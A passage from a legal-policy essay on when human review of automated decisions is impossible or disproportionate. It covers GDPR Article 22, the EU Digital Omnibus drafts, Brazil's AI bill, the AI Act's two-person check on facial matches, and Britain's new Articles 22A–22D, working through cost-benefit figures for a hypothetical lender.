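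If there really were an output that no human could judge, the deployer would also be unable to offer a meaningful human review after the decision. A lender that lacks the time or staff to review every decision beforehand can more easily do so afterwards, because it has to examine only the files of applicants who ask for a human and can take days over each one. But the extra time wouldn't help a reviewer who lacked the understanding to assess the refusal.

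A deployer that claims the contract exemption by arguing that no human could make sense of the decision undermines its own position, because Article 22(3) obliges it to offer human intervention and a right to contest. It may be able to show that the system is accurate on average, but the applicant has a right to contest her own refusal. The deployer would do better to use a model whose results people can check. If a simpler model predicts nearly as well, the deployer has chosen to make decisions that nobody can review.

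### A process with no place for a reviewer

Suppose the lender's software sends the model's refusals straight to applicants' inboxes. It has no queue to hold refusals, no screen that shows a clerk the whole file and no button to reverse the result. No employee has authority to grant a loan. If a regulator asked the lender to start reviewing refusals tomorrow, the lender could truthfully say it can't. But it could fix this within a few months, and it could have avoided the problem by designing the software differently.

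A deployer should not be able to rely on an obstacle of this kind. English contract law has a similar limit. It releases people from a contract that has become impossible to perform, but not if their own choice made it impossible. Article 25 of the GDPR, on data protection by design, applies more directly. It requires a deployer to put safeguards in place when it decides how to process the data, as well as during the processing. The deployer may take the cost and the state of the art into account, so it does not have to adopt every possible safeguard. But a lender that never considered where a reviewer might fit has broken the rule before it receives its first application.

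Article 25 currently binds only the deployer, which often did not write the software and may have bought it from a company that included no way to override it. The member states' drafts of the EU's Digital Omnibus would extend the duty to processors, the companies that handle personal data on a deployer's behalf. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, presents this as a way to make compliance easier for deployers. The change could also make it harder for each company to blame the other for the lack of a human reviewer.

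A serious objection to excluding self-created obstacles is that nearly every obstacle is self-created to some degree. Banks chose to offer instant payments, and the employer with 50,000 applications chose a form that people can complete in two minutes. If any such choice defeated a deployer's claim of impossibility, almost no claim could succeed.

One test for impossibility is whether the deployer could have offered substantially the same service with a reviewer in the process. A bank could not do so for card payments, because a payment that takes an hour is a different and much worse service. A lender that left out a review queue and an override button could have included them without any loss to its customers.

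The lender's claim that prior human review is impossible is weak for instant refusals. Applicants value an instant approval but gain less from an instant refusal. A refused applicant can apply elsewhere sooner, which may matter if her boiler has broken down, but she might prefer to wait two days for a better chance of getting the loan. If the lender approved most people within seconds and told the rest that a person would review their application, it would keep most of what makes the service attractive.

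### How impossibility enters EU law

Deployers who claim that human review is impossible usually rely on Article 22's contract exemption, which requires the decision to be "necessary" for the contract. The less feasible human review is, the easier it is to argue that automation is necessary.

The Article 29 Working Party accepted a version of this argument in its guidelines, revised in February 2018. It acknowledged that the quantity of data can sometimes make routine human involvement impractical or impossible. Under the guidelines, the deployer must still show that automation is necessary. It isn't necessary if another effective method would achieve the same goal with less intrusion on privacy.

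The guidelines give the example of a popular employer that advertises a job and receives tens of thousands of applications. The employer may find it practically impossible to identify suitable candidates without first using a fully automated system to sift out irrelevant applications. Automation may then be necessary to draw up a shortlist, with the intention of entering into a contract with one of the applicants.

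The example covers only an exceptional volume of applications and a system that only removes irrelevant ones, such as those from people without a licence that the job requires. It does not justify a system that ranks the remaining candidates by predicted performance or chooses the person to hire. An employer that gets 50,000 applications every spring also has a weaker case than one that gets them unexpectedly, because it has a year to find people to read them, state the requirements more clearly in the advertisement or spread its recruitment over several months.

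The guidelines also treat "impractical" and "impossible" as close in meaning, which gives deployers some leeway. Using sixty readers for two weeks is impractical for most employers but impossible for only some. Deployers must still look for less intrusive methods, which limits that leeway. If the invented lender claimed that it couldn't review 30,000 refusals, a regulator could point to the seven clerks or suggest that the lender automate only the approvals.

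The test's strictness depends on what counts as an effective alternative. On a strict reading, the deployer fails the test whenever a person could have made the decision, however slowly. On a moderate reading, a human process is an effective alternative only if it serves the purpose of the contract about as well as the automated one. A careful human decision after five days would be effective for someone planning a kitchen, but perhaps not for someone who needs heating tonight. The moderate reading fits the guidelines better because they refer to methods that achieve the same goal.

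### The Digital Omnibus change to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposed to settle this question in the deployer's favour. The Commission's explanatory recital, reproduced with the member states' edits in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), would no longer require that a decision "could be taken only by solely automated processing" to be necessary for a contract. A deployer could automate the decision even if a human could also make it. If several automated methods were equally effective, the deployer should use the less intrusive one.

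Under the Commission's recital, a regulator would compare the lender's system with other automated systems rather than with a clerk, as the 2018 guidelines allow. The lender would no longer have to argue that human review is impossible, and the seven clerks would be irrelevant. After a decision, the lender would still have to offer applicants human intervention and let them comment on the decision and contest it.

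Supporters of the change can point to the wording of Article 22, under which "the decision" must be necessary for the contract. A lender can't lend responsibly without deciding whether the applicant is creditworthy, so the decision is necessary whoever makes it. Supporters can also argue that under the very strict reading, the exemption would cover almost no cases. People granted loans and hired staff long before computers existed, and they could make almost any decision with enough time and enough colleagues. The legislature presumably did not write an exemption that nobody could use. With the recital, deployers would also no longer need to present a saving in staff costs as an impossibility.

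The argument from the wording is weaker than it looks, because "the decision" in paragraph 2 refers back to the decision in paragraph 1, which is based solely on automated processing. The natural question is therefore whether a solely automated decision is necessary, and the lender's need to make some decision does not answer it.

Under the Commission's reading, the prohibition would also rarely apply in private business. Recital 71 of the GDPR illustrates the prohibition with online credit refusals and online recruitment, which both come before a possible contract. If the exemption applied whenever a contract required a decision, it would cover both examples. The prohibition would still matter for public authorities and for companies that have no contract with the person, such as a credit agency that sells scores to banks.

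Consent would also lose most of its purpose. If a deployer could rely on the contract exemption without showing that a human alternative was unworkable, it would have no reason to keep one available for people who decline consent.

In its *Assessment of the first draft*, EDRi raises the related objection that the proposal could make automated decisions easier to justify in contractual settings, and urges negotiators not to reopen Article 22 at all. According to the Council of the EU's note of June 2026, *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2016/1679, (EU) 2018/1724*, the Commission maintained that the package as a whole would preserve existing standards of protection, but many member states repeatedly complained that it had not provided an impact assessment, particularly for the changes to the GDPR. Governments therefore had no official estimate of how many people would lose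 prior human review or how much deployers would save.

The supporters are right that the very strict reading is too demanding, but the moderate reading already solves that problem. Under the moderate reading, if the human process would serve the customer noticeably worse, a deployer may automate a decision even though a human could make it. The Commission went further by removing the human process from the comparison.

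### What the member states did with it

The first compromise text, dated 20 February 2026, deleted the Commission's change to Article 22 along with the recital, which EDRi welcomed. In April, after several governments had asked for a compromise on Article 22, the Council's presidency brought back a milder amendment. It kept the right not to be subject to automated decisions, as a prohibition with limited exemptions. The exemptions stayed as they are in the GDPR, and the clarification about contracts appeared only in the recital.

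The Council of the EU's third draft, *EU Council Omnibus Third Compromise text May 27 2026* (2026), keeps the recital. It again states that a deployer may automate a decision that a human could make, and need not show that only a machine could make it.

Moving the clarification into a recital matters legally because courts use recitals to interpret an article, but a recital can't override the article. If Article 22 still says "necessary", a court could accept that the availability of a human doesn't automatically defeat the deployer's case, and still ask what automation adds for the customer. The deployer would reply that the recital contains no such condition. The compromise makes the contract exemption easier to use, but how much easier would depend on the courts.

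By June, the presidency was no longer asking the member states' ambassadors for guidance on Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. They had stopped arguing about Article 22 by the summer, so the position probably follows the May draft on this point.

The European Parliament has yet to agree its own position. By 12 October, its members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the parts of the package on the GDPR and online privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking*. Noyb, which campaigns for privacy and takes companies to court, graded each amendment by whether it would strengthen or weaken privacy. The centre-right European People's Party scored worst, while the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left had positive scores. The scores are only a rough guide to how members might vote on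 Article 22, because they combine amendments on many different privacy rules and reflect noyb's own judgement. In March, EU leaders had called for agreement on all the pending simplification packages before the end of 2026.

### Brazil's bill: impossibility as an express exemption

Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced Brazil's bill 2338/2023 in May 2023, after a committee of jurists had worked on it for a year. Article 10 of the original text lets a person request human intervention or review if an AI system's decision, prediction or recommendation has relevant legal effects or a significant impact on their interests. The article explicitly exempts the deployer from providing human intervention or review if doing so is "proven to be impossible".

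The exemption therefore removes the right to human intervention on request, which the GDPR treats as one of the minimum safeguards. In return, the deployer must take effective alternative measures to ensure that the contested decision is analysed again in light of the person's arguments, and that she receives reparation for any damage.

The word "proven" suggests that the deployer must supply evidence, but the article doesn't specify what kind or who assesses it, and it doesn't define impossibility. Because Article 10 applies after the decision, a lack of time will rarely qualify. The bank that blocked a card payment in a fraction of a second can have someone review the block the same afternoon. A large number of decisions will seldom qualify either, since only some people ask for a review. That leaves outputs that no human can judge and processes without a place for a reviewer. The article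 doesn't expressly exclude obstacles that the deployer created, so a court would have to decide whether a company can benefit from never having trained anyone to handle requests.

If no human can review the decision, it isn't clear who considers the person's arguments under the alternative measures. A deployer could correct the data and run the system again, or have a second, independent system examine the case. Either might catch the stranger's debt in the credit report, but wouldn't help someone who argues that the system ignores something important about her, such as a recent illness, unless the second system can take it into account. The duty of reparation is easier to apply. It compensates a wrongly refused applicant for having to take a more expensive loan, and gives deployers a financial reason not to claim impossibility too readily.

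Article 11 has no exemption for impossibility. If a decision's impact is irreversible or difficult to reverse, or if the decision may endanger someone's life or physical safety, people must be significantly involved and a human must make the final determination. This division is sensible because later review can do little for someone who has already suffered irreversible harm. If prior review is impossible in such a case, the deployer cannot automate the decision.

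This rule is hard to apply to self-driving cars. Braking or swerving is an automated decision that may endanger someone's life, and no human can confirm it in time. Read literally, Article 11 would forbid such cars. Yet Article 17 of the same bill lists autonomous vehicles among the high-risk systems that companies may operate under stricter obligations. A court could reconcile the two articles by requiring a human determination for the decision to put the car on the road under certain conditions, instead of for each time it brakes or swerves. A bank could then argue that its managers made the final human determination when they approved the fraud system. The court would have to explain why approval in advance is acceptable for a car, which has to react at once to avoid a collision, but not for decisions that could wait for a person.

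### The later versions of the bill

The bill changed considerably before the Senate voted on it. A special committee approved a new version on 5 December 2024, and *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) compares it with earlier drafts. Zanatta and Rielli both work for Data Privacy Brasil, which contributed to the bill and supported its adoption. The committee's version gives people a right to human review, but the extent of that right depends on the context, the risks and how far the technology has developed. The original bill used similar words in its general list of rights, but its specific rule on review allowed review to be skipped on the much stricter condition that it was proven impossible.

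The original Article 10 required a deployer to provide a human reviewer unless it proved that this was impossible. The committee's new condition is a matter of degree, so a deployer can argue that the context calls for a lighter review or that the risk is too small to justify a thorough one. The committee's version also requires deployers of high-risk systems always to take "effective and proportional measures". The word "proportional" lets them argue about cost, which they could not do under the original Article 10.

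The reference to the state of the art could help the affected person because it makes generally available technology relevant, so a deployer can't just point to the system it bought. If competing products let a clerk open the file and reverse a refusal, a lender whose software lacks these functions will find it hard to argue that human review is beyond the state of the art. This would rule out some obstacles that deployers create themselves, but it would not help against a lender that has the right software and too few staff.

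The committee's version also gives the rights to explanation, contest and human review only to people affected by high-risk systems. Article 10 of the original bill applied to any system whose output had a relevant legal effect or a significant impact. The original also expressly classed credit scoring as high-risk, but it is not among the high-risk uses that Zanatta and Rielli list for the new version, though the authorities could add new ones. A refused borrower might therefore have no right to human review, however the bill defined impossibility, unless credit counted as an essential private service, which is still on the list.

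The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Brazil's Congress. As of late November 2025, it had not become law.

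## When prior human review would take disproportionate effort

Article 22 contains no exemption for disproportionate effort. The hypothetical lender could hire clerks to read its refusals, so it can't claim that prior human review is impossible, only that paying them would cost more than the protection is worth. A lender can mention these costs when it argues that automation is necessary for a contract, but they don't by themselves make an automated refusal lawful.

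Other parts of the GDPR excuse organisations from duties that would take disproportionate effort, and the EU's AI Act applies a similar standard to human checks on facial recognition. Legislators deciding where to require prior review also have to consider how much effort it takes.

### What to weigh against what

A lender cannot fairly justify skipping review by comparing its yearly wage bill for clerks, say €200,000, with the €800 that one wrongly refused applicant loses by borrowing elsewhere, because the wage bill covers reviewing everyone. The applicant also cannot fairly compare her €800 with the few euros it would have cost to read her file, because nobody knew her refusal was a mistake when the lender had to decide whether to open the file.

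A fair comparison of the cost of review and the harm it prevents counts the same people on both sides. It can compare the cost of reviewing every refusal with the total harm those reviews would prevent, or the cost of one review with the harm an average review would prevent. Both methods give the same answer. A large number of cases doesn't make review disproportionate, because a lender with twice as many refusals pays twice as much for review and prevents twice as much harm.

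The comparison should count only the harm that prior review would prevent and later review would not. If an applicant would have got her refusal reversed a week later by asking for human review, prior review saves her only the week's delay and the trouble of asking.

### The same phrase elsewhere in the GDPR

Under Article 14, an organisation that obtains someone's data from another source must tell that person about it. Article 14(5)(b) removes this duty if telling people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, particularly when the data are used for archiving, research or statistics. Recital 62 lists the number of people, the age of the data and any safeguards as relevant factors. For example, historians with a fifty-year-old dataset on 20,000 people and no contact details would not have to trace each person.

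Under European regulators' guidance, the organisation should weigh its effort against the effect on people of not being told, and record its reasoning. It must also protect them in other ways, including by publishing the information.

Article 19 uses the same words for corrections. An organisation that corrects or erases data must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If a credit agency deletes someone else's debt from an applicant's report, it should tell the lenders that received the old version. It might be able to justify not contacting hundreds of companies that looked at the report years ago, but it could hardly justify not telling the lender that refused the applicant last week.

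Courts have read the Article 14 exemption narrowly. Bisnode, a business information company, took people's details from Polish public registers without telling all of them. Digital Policy Alert's *Supreme Administrative Court ruling upholding Personal Data Protection Office fine against Bisnode* records that in September 2023, Poland's Supreme Administrative Court upheld the finding that the regulator could fine the company. According to the regulator, UODO, the court held that the exemption should mainly serve public purposes such as research and archives. But the court sent back the part of the case about people who no longer ran a business and the amount of the fine, which had been more than 943,000 złoty.

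In Britain, the credit reference agency Experian had not sent a privacy notice to about 5.3 million of the 51 million people whose data it processed, arguing that notifying them would take disproportionate effort. According to the law firm Wiggin, a tribunal found that a considerable business expense is not necessarily a disproportionate effort, and that Experian should have met this expense over time as part of routine compliance. Conventus Law's *Transparency is central but perhaps only if you care to read* adds that the tribunal still required Experian to do less to remedy the breach than the regulator wanted. The regulator appealed and lost, as SCL's *Upper Tribunal issues ruling in ICO Experian case* (2024) reports.

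The Experian reasoning would count against a lender that had issued unreviewed refusals for years and then complained about the cost of reviewing the backlog. The lender would also bear the burden of proof. The GDPR requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply, so one that claims an exemption must produce the figures to support it.

### Whether those readings carry over

German courts have considered whether the exemption for disproportionate effort in Article 14 of the GDPR can extend to the right of access in Article 15, which has no such exemption. A company director asked a tax office for the personal data it held on him. The office let him inspect files but would not send him all of them, and a lower court agreed that a full answer would take disproportionate effort. In January 2025 the Bundesfinanzhof, Germany's highest tax court, overturned that judgment (*Kein Recht zur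 Verweigerung einer Auskunft nach Art. 15 DSGVO bei unverhältnismäßigem Aufwand*, 2025). It found no accidental gap in the GDPR that an analogy with Article 14 could fill, and held that a recital cannot create a restriction missing from the articles.

The Bundesfinanzhof acknowledged that some legal commentators disagree with its view. The EDPB agrees with the court, and its draft guidelines stated that the right of access has no general exception based on the effort involved. The law firm Arthur Cox found this somewhat surprising, because recital 4 of the GDPR says that data protection is not an absolute right and must be balanced against other rights.

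The case for applying the exemption is even weaker under Article 22, which has its own list of exemptions. One of the German court's arguments doesn't carry over, though. The court contrasted access, which people have to request, with the duty to inform everyone under Article 14. Prior human review is like that duty because it also covers people who never ask for it, so the effort involved can grow in the same way. That is a reason for a legislature to consider an exemption, but it doesn't show that one already exists.

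Notices and reviews also differ in what can replace them. If writing to 20,000 people is too expensive, an organisation can publish one notice for all of them, at much the same cost as for twenty. This is a good reason to take the number of people into account, as recital 62 does. But publishing a notice would not reveal that one applicant's credit report contains a stranger's debt. A lender that skips prior review needs another way to check individual files, which the rights in Article 22(3) are meant to provide.

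### What the lender would pay

If clerks who cost €40 an hour spend 10 minutes on each of the lender's 30,000 annual refusals, the reviews take 5,000 hours and cost €200,000 a year, or about €6.67 each. If the clerks catch 60% of the 1,500 wrong refusals, they correct 900, at about €222 per correction. At 20 minutes per review, the pace assumed earlier for the lender's seven clerks, each correction would cost about €444 unless the extra time helped them find more mistakes.

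If each of the 900 wrongly refused applicants would otherwise lose €800, the reviews prevent €720,000 of harm at a cost of €200,000. Suppose a fifth of them would have had their refusals reversed afterwards without lasting harm. Prior review then protects the other 720 at a cost of €278 each, which is still less than the €800 each would lose.

Prior review also earns the lender money, because it corrects wrong refusals of customers who would have repaid. If the lender earns €150 on an average loan, the 900 corrections bring in €135,000 and reduce the net cost of review to €65,000. A lender that reports only the wage bill therefore overstates the effort.

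But clerks also make mistakes. Of the 30,000 refusals, 28,500 are correct, and if the clerks wrongly reverse just 1% of these, the lender makes 285 loans it should have refused. At an average loss of €2,000 each, these loans cost it €570,000, far more than the clerks' wages. Including wages, each useful correction now costs about €856, so review is no longer worthwhile when the harm is €800. The lender could reduce this risk by letting clerks correct facts, such as the stranger's debt, and rerun the model, but not override its prediction on instinct. The clerks would then catch fewer mistakes of judgement.

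### The break-even rule

Leaving wrongful reversals and the lender's extra profit aside, the calculation reduces to a simple condition. Prior human review pays when:

**error rate × catch rate × harm > cost per review**

The error rate is the share of reviewed decisions that are wrong, and the catch rate is the share of those mistakes that reviewers correct. For the lender, these rates are 5% and 60%, so 3% of reviews correct a wrong refusal. At €6.67 per review, each correction costs about €222, so review is worthwhile if a wrong refusal causes more harm than that.

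American negligence law has a similar test, the Learned Hand formula, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin applies the formula to human oversight and finds its terms hard to measure. Htin argues that when a hospital uses AI to find tumours that doctors cannot see, the burden of checking its output approaches infinity. In the break-even rule, the same problem appears as a catch rate near zero, which means that even a review that takes little effort is wasted. The Hand formula is usually applied to precautions that are assumed to work, but human reviewers often miss mistakes, so a test for human review must also include the catch rate.

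### From a small loan to a lost home

Only the harm changes from row to row in the table. The lender's cost stays at €6.67 per review, its error rate at 5% and its catch rate at 60%. The last column shows the error rate at which review would break even. All amounts are illustrative.

| Consequence of a wrong decision | Harm | Harm prevented per review | Break-even error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
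| A dearer loan for a washing machine | €40 | €1.20 | 28% |
| A dearer loan for a car | €800 | €24 | 1.4% |
| Two months without platform work | €3,600 | €108 | 0.31% |
| Loss of a home | €20,000 | €600 | 0.056% |

Review is worth the money for the washing machine only if more than a quarter of refusals are wrong. For the home, it is worth the money even if only one decision in 1,800 is wrong, and at the lender's error rate a reviewer could spend up to 15 hours on each file. The harm therefore affects how thorough a review should be as well as whether to have one, so ten minutes may be plenty for a car loan but too little for an eviction.

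American constitutional law makes a similar distinction for decisions by public authorities. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before officials stopped someone's welfare payments, because the person might have nothing to live on while waiting for an appeal. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed officials to stop disability benefits before a full hearing, partly because those benefits did not depend on financial need. The Court weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and the likely value of extra safeguards against the public interest, including the cost. These factors are close to the terms of the break-even rule, although the Court did not quantify them.

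Uber's case shows how few reviews a deployer may need when the harm is serious. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling reports that the company told Reuters it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low customer ratings in 2021. Uber cited this number in arguing that the fine was disproportionate. But if a reviewer spent two hours on each driver at €40 an hour, all 126 reviews would cost only about €10,000. If each wrongful deactivation caused €3,600 of harm and reviewers caught 60% of them, the reviews would cover their cost if about 4% of the deactivations were wrong. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. The 126 also exclude drivers suspended for suspected fraud, who may have been far more numerous, though Uber says those suspensions were usually brief.

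### Two people to confirm a face

The EU's AI Act, a separate law from the GDPR, uses proportionality to limit human review, but only where it requires a check by two people. Article 14(5), which Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) reproduce in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

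The two-person requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A law has to provide for this exception, so a police force can't claim it by citing its staffing budget. A supermarket can't use the exception, whatever its costs. The article does not define "disproportionate" or set out how lawmakers should weigh the burden against the risk to the person identified.

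The exception also removes only the requirement that two people separately verify a match. The AI Act's general oversight rules still apply, so the system must allow a human overseer to disregard or reverse its output. But those rules do not expressly require someone to confirm every match before anyone acts on it, so a national law using the exception would need to say whether one person still had to check.

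Article 14's rules for these systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is separate from the proposed changes to Article 22, postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification.

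Lawmakers can use the break-even rule to assess the second reviewer separately from the first. Suppose a system produces 1,000 matches, of which 100 are false, and each check takes five minutes at €40 an hour. The first officer rejects 80 of the false matches, at a cost of about €42 per false match found, and confirms the other 920 matches. A second officer with the same catch rate checks those 920 and finds 16 of the remaining 20 false matches, at about €192 per false match found.

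The second check costs more than four times as much per mistake caught, but €192 is small compared with the harm of a wrongful arrest. It would be harder to justify if a match led only to one extra question at a border desk. If the second officer knows what the first decided and catches only four of the remaining mistakes, the cost rises to about €767 each, which is why it is important to verify the match separately. In an urgent search, police could object to the delay, which may matter much more than the wages.

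### Putting a price on a right

Some people will object to the whole calculation because they see human review as a matter of rights. A person whose livelihood is at stake may deserve to have someone consider her case even if the answer doesn't change. Under the break-even rule, the 28,500 reviews that confirm a correct refusal count for nothing, but an applicant may find it easier to accept a refusal from someone who has read her file.

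Procedures still cost money, and a legislature that refuses to compare costs and benefits will choose a level of protection without knowing what it gives up. The GDPR allows deployers to consider cost when they choose safeguards under Article 25. The objection is stronger against letting deployers do the calculation in their own cases. A lender benefits from low estimates of harm and high estimates of cost, and a person shouldn't lose a right because of a calculation she has never seen. A legislature can use the same figures to set a general rule and exclude severe harms from the trade-off.

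Money is also a bad measure of harm when people's incomes differ. A surgeon who pays €5,000 too much for a mortgage loses more than a claimant who misses €300 of benefits, but the claimant may go hungry. If reviewers chose cases by the euros at stake alone, they would check the surgeon's file over the claimant's. Lawmakers should weigh hardship instead, as the Supreme Court did when it distinguished welfare from disability benefits.

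### Different people pay and benefit

The lender pays the clerks, but applicants bear most of the harm from wrong refusals, so a lender that considers only profit will fund too little review. If it earns €150 from each corrected refusal and each correction costs €222, it loses money even when each correction saves an applicant €800. Society gains from these reviews, but the lender has no financial reason to carry them out unless the law requires them or makes it pay for the harm.

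The lender can pass the €200,000 cost on to the 70,000 applicants it approves, at less than €3 each. They might reasonably accept this as a kind of insurance, since none of them knew in advance whether the system would get their application right. This would be less fair if the cost fell mainly on people who already struggle to borrow.

Averages can also hide which applicants most need review. Suppose the lender refuses 2,000 freelancers, 600 of them wrongly. Their error rate is 30%, so reviewing their files is worth the cost once a wrongful refusal causes more than about €37 of harm. For the other 28,000 refusals, 900 of them wrong, the harm has to exceed about €346. If the lender used its overall break-even point of €222 to justify skipping review when a wrongful refusal causes a €200 loss, freelancers would miss out on a check whose expected benefit to them is well above its cost.

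### Error rates that nobody has measured

The lender needs an error rate to show that review is disproportionate, and it can estimate one only by reviewing refusals, but a random sample will do. Suppose experienced staff spend an hour on each of 500 refusals, at a cost of €20,000, and find that 25 are wrong. The true error rate is then probably between 3% and 7%. That range is narrow enough to decide whether review is disproportionate for car loans, where review breaks even at 1.4%, but not where the loss is close to €222.

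Checking a sample of decisions can reveal factual mistakes more reliably than mistaken predictions. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) note that when a credit decision is made, there is no true outcome to check the prediction against. The lender could lend to a few randomly chosen applicants below the threshold and see who repays, though it would lose money on some.

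The catch rate also needs testing. Langer and colleagues suggest studies in which overseers work with a system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice and correct its mistakes. The lender could plant 100 refusals it knows are wrong among the clerks' ordinary files and count how many the clerks reverse. Such tests take money and expertise, and the results may not carry over to another task or an updated system. Checking only that clerks have training and an override button is cheaper, but it can't show whether they catch mistakes.

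A small lender that finds even the tests expensive could use a cautious estimate or share a study with similar firms. But if it has no evidence, it hasn't shown that review would take disproportionate effort.

### Reviewing only some of the decisions

A deployer should also compare full review with cheaper versions before it gives up on review. The lender has already made the largest saving by reviewing only adverse decisions. Having its clerks read all 100,000 applications would cost about €667,000 and correct the same 900 wrongful refusals, at €741 each. The clerks might also spot some loans that the system shouldn't have granted, but that would mostly benefit the lender.

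The lender could go further and review only borderline scores. Suppose 6,000 refused applicants scored just below the threshold, and 700 of the 1,500 mistakes are among them. Reviewing these files would cost €40,000 and correct 420 mistakes, at about €95 each. Reviewing the other 24,000 files would cost €160,000 and correct 480 mistakes, at about €333 each. If a wrong refusal costs an applicant €800, the lender should review the borderline files first but has no good reason to skip the rest. If it costs the applicant only €200, the lender should stop after the borderline files.

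Reviewing only borderline cases would miss many of the mistakes that a person is best at finding. If a stranger's unpaid debt is recorded in an applicant's file by mistake, her estimated chance of repaying may fall from 95% to 10%, which is too far below the threshold to count as borderline. The lender would need other triggers for review to catch the error, such as an address that doesn't match or a debt that contradicts her application form.

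The lender's definition of "borderline" also matters. Sargeant and colleagues measure a model's uncertainty by Shannon entropy, which peaks at 1 bit when the model gives each outcome a 50% chance and falls to zero when it gives one outcome a 100% chance. An applicant with an 84% chance of repaying has an entropy of about 0.63 bits. If the lender sent its clerks the most uncertain predictions, they would read the files of applicants with about a 50% chance of repaying and might never reach those who narrowly missed the lender's 85% threshold.

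Predictions also tend to be less certain for groups that appear rarely in past records. The authors warn that if a system withholds uncertain predictions and leaves those cases to unaided staff, people from these groups could face slower and less consistent reviews, possibly in breach of British discrimination law. They consider it legally safer to show staff the prediction with a warning, though they are unsure whether this leads to better decisions. The lender's scheme is less of a problem because it sends a clerk only the applications the system would otherwise refuse, so those applicants wait longer but gain a chance of getting the loan. If the lender also held back borderline approvals, some groups would wait longer for loans that others got at once.

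Reviewing a random sample helps few of the people refused this year. Checking 3,000 refusals would cost €20,000 and correct about 90 mistakes, again at €222 each, but leave 1,410 uncorrected. It might also reveal that the model underrates freelancers. If the lender fixed this and prevented 300 wrong refusals the following year, the check would have cost about €67 per refusal prevented, plus the cost of the repair. Sampling is therefore useful alongside the review of individual cases, but shouldn't replace it when a single mistake can lose someone a home.

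If the lender's clerks properly review the 6,000 borderline refusals, those decisions fall outside the Article 22 prohibition, even where the clerks confirm the result. That follows from *Inhalt und Grenzen des Auskunftsanspruchs nach Art. 15 DSGVO* (2025), a second judgment from the Bundesfinanzhof, the German tax court. The other 24,000 still need an exemption, however little each review would have achieved.

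## Laws that settle the matter in advance

Under Article 22, a lender that issues 24,000 refusals without prior human review must show that consent, a contract or a statute allows it. A legislature can settle this for deployers in advance by deciding, for a whole class of decisions, whether rights exercised after the decision may replace prior human review. EU countries can do so through the exemption in Article 22 for decisions that national law authorises. Britain, which is outside the EU, has rewritten the article itself. American states never had a general prohibition, so their new laws add rights to a practice that was already lawful.

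These laws differ widely in how they define which automated decisions may skip prior human review. In Britain the test is mainly whether the data are sensitive, in German insurance law whether the claimant gets what she asked for, and in laws on public administration how much judgement the decision needs. California lets the deployer choose. Under EU law on platform work, the answer depends on what the worker stands to lose.

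### Britain: permission by default

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the British GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The British GDPR keeps its EU title, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). A deployer may now make most significant decisions without any human involvement if it provides the four safeguards in Article 22C: it must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the change is not retroactive, so the new articles apply only from 5 February 2026.

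If the invented lender moved to Britain, it could send all 30,000 refusals without an employee reading one. It would still need a lawful basis for using applicants' data, but this requirement is easier to meet than the old exemptions. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles in March 2026. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) lists consent, contract, public tasks and legitimate interests among the possible bases. A lender that relies on legitimate interests has to weigh its interest against the applicants', but it doesn't have to show that automation is necessary for the loan contract.

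British law is therefore now close to the reading of Article 22 as only a right to object, except that applicants object after they are refused. If one in fifty refused applicants asks for human review, staff again read only 600 files a year.

The old restriction still applies, in a modified form, to sensitive data. Under Article 22B, a deployer may not base a significant decision even partly on such data without human involvement, unless it meets one of two conditions. The first is that the decision rests entirely on personal data that the person has explicitly agreed to let the deployer process. The second is that there is a substantial public interest in using the data, and the decision either is necessary for a contract or has a basis in law.

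If the lender's model infers illness from pharmacy payments, the word "partly" brings the whole decision under Article 22B, including the parts about income and debts. Read literally, the consent condition then requires the applicant's explicit consent for all of her data, not only the health data. The lender's simplest course is to keep sensitive data out of the model.

Parliament kept the stricter rule for sensitive data, where people most fear discrimination, but that isn't always where mistakes do the most harm. A British landlord may automatically reject a family's application for a home using rent records alone, without anyone reviewing it first. Yet an insurer that refuses someone holiday cover because of a diagnosis may need to involve a person.

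Article 22B also rules out solely automated decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new lawful basis for purposes such as preventing crime and responding to emergencies. Organisations that use this basis don't have to weigh their interest against the person's, which is presumably why Parliament wanted a human involved. A shop that wants to ban suspected thieves automatically could still try the ordinary legitimate interests basis, which requires that weighing.

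If both Houses of Parliament approve, ministers can make regulations under Article 22D that specify what counts as meaningful human involvement, which decisions have a significant effect and what the safeguards must include. They could require deployers to answer challenges within a week, but they could also declare that a clerk who clears refusals in batches is meaningfully involved. The lender's applicants would then lose all four safeguards, because Article 22C applies only when a decision is solely automated.

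### What the British regulator expects

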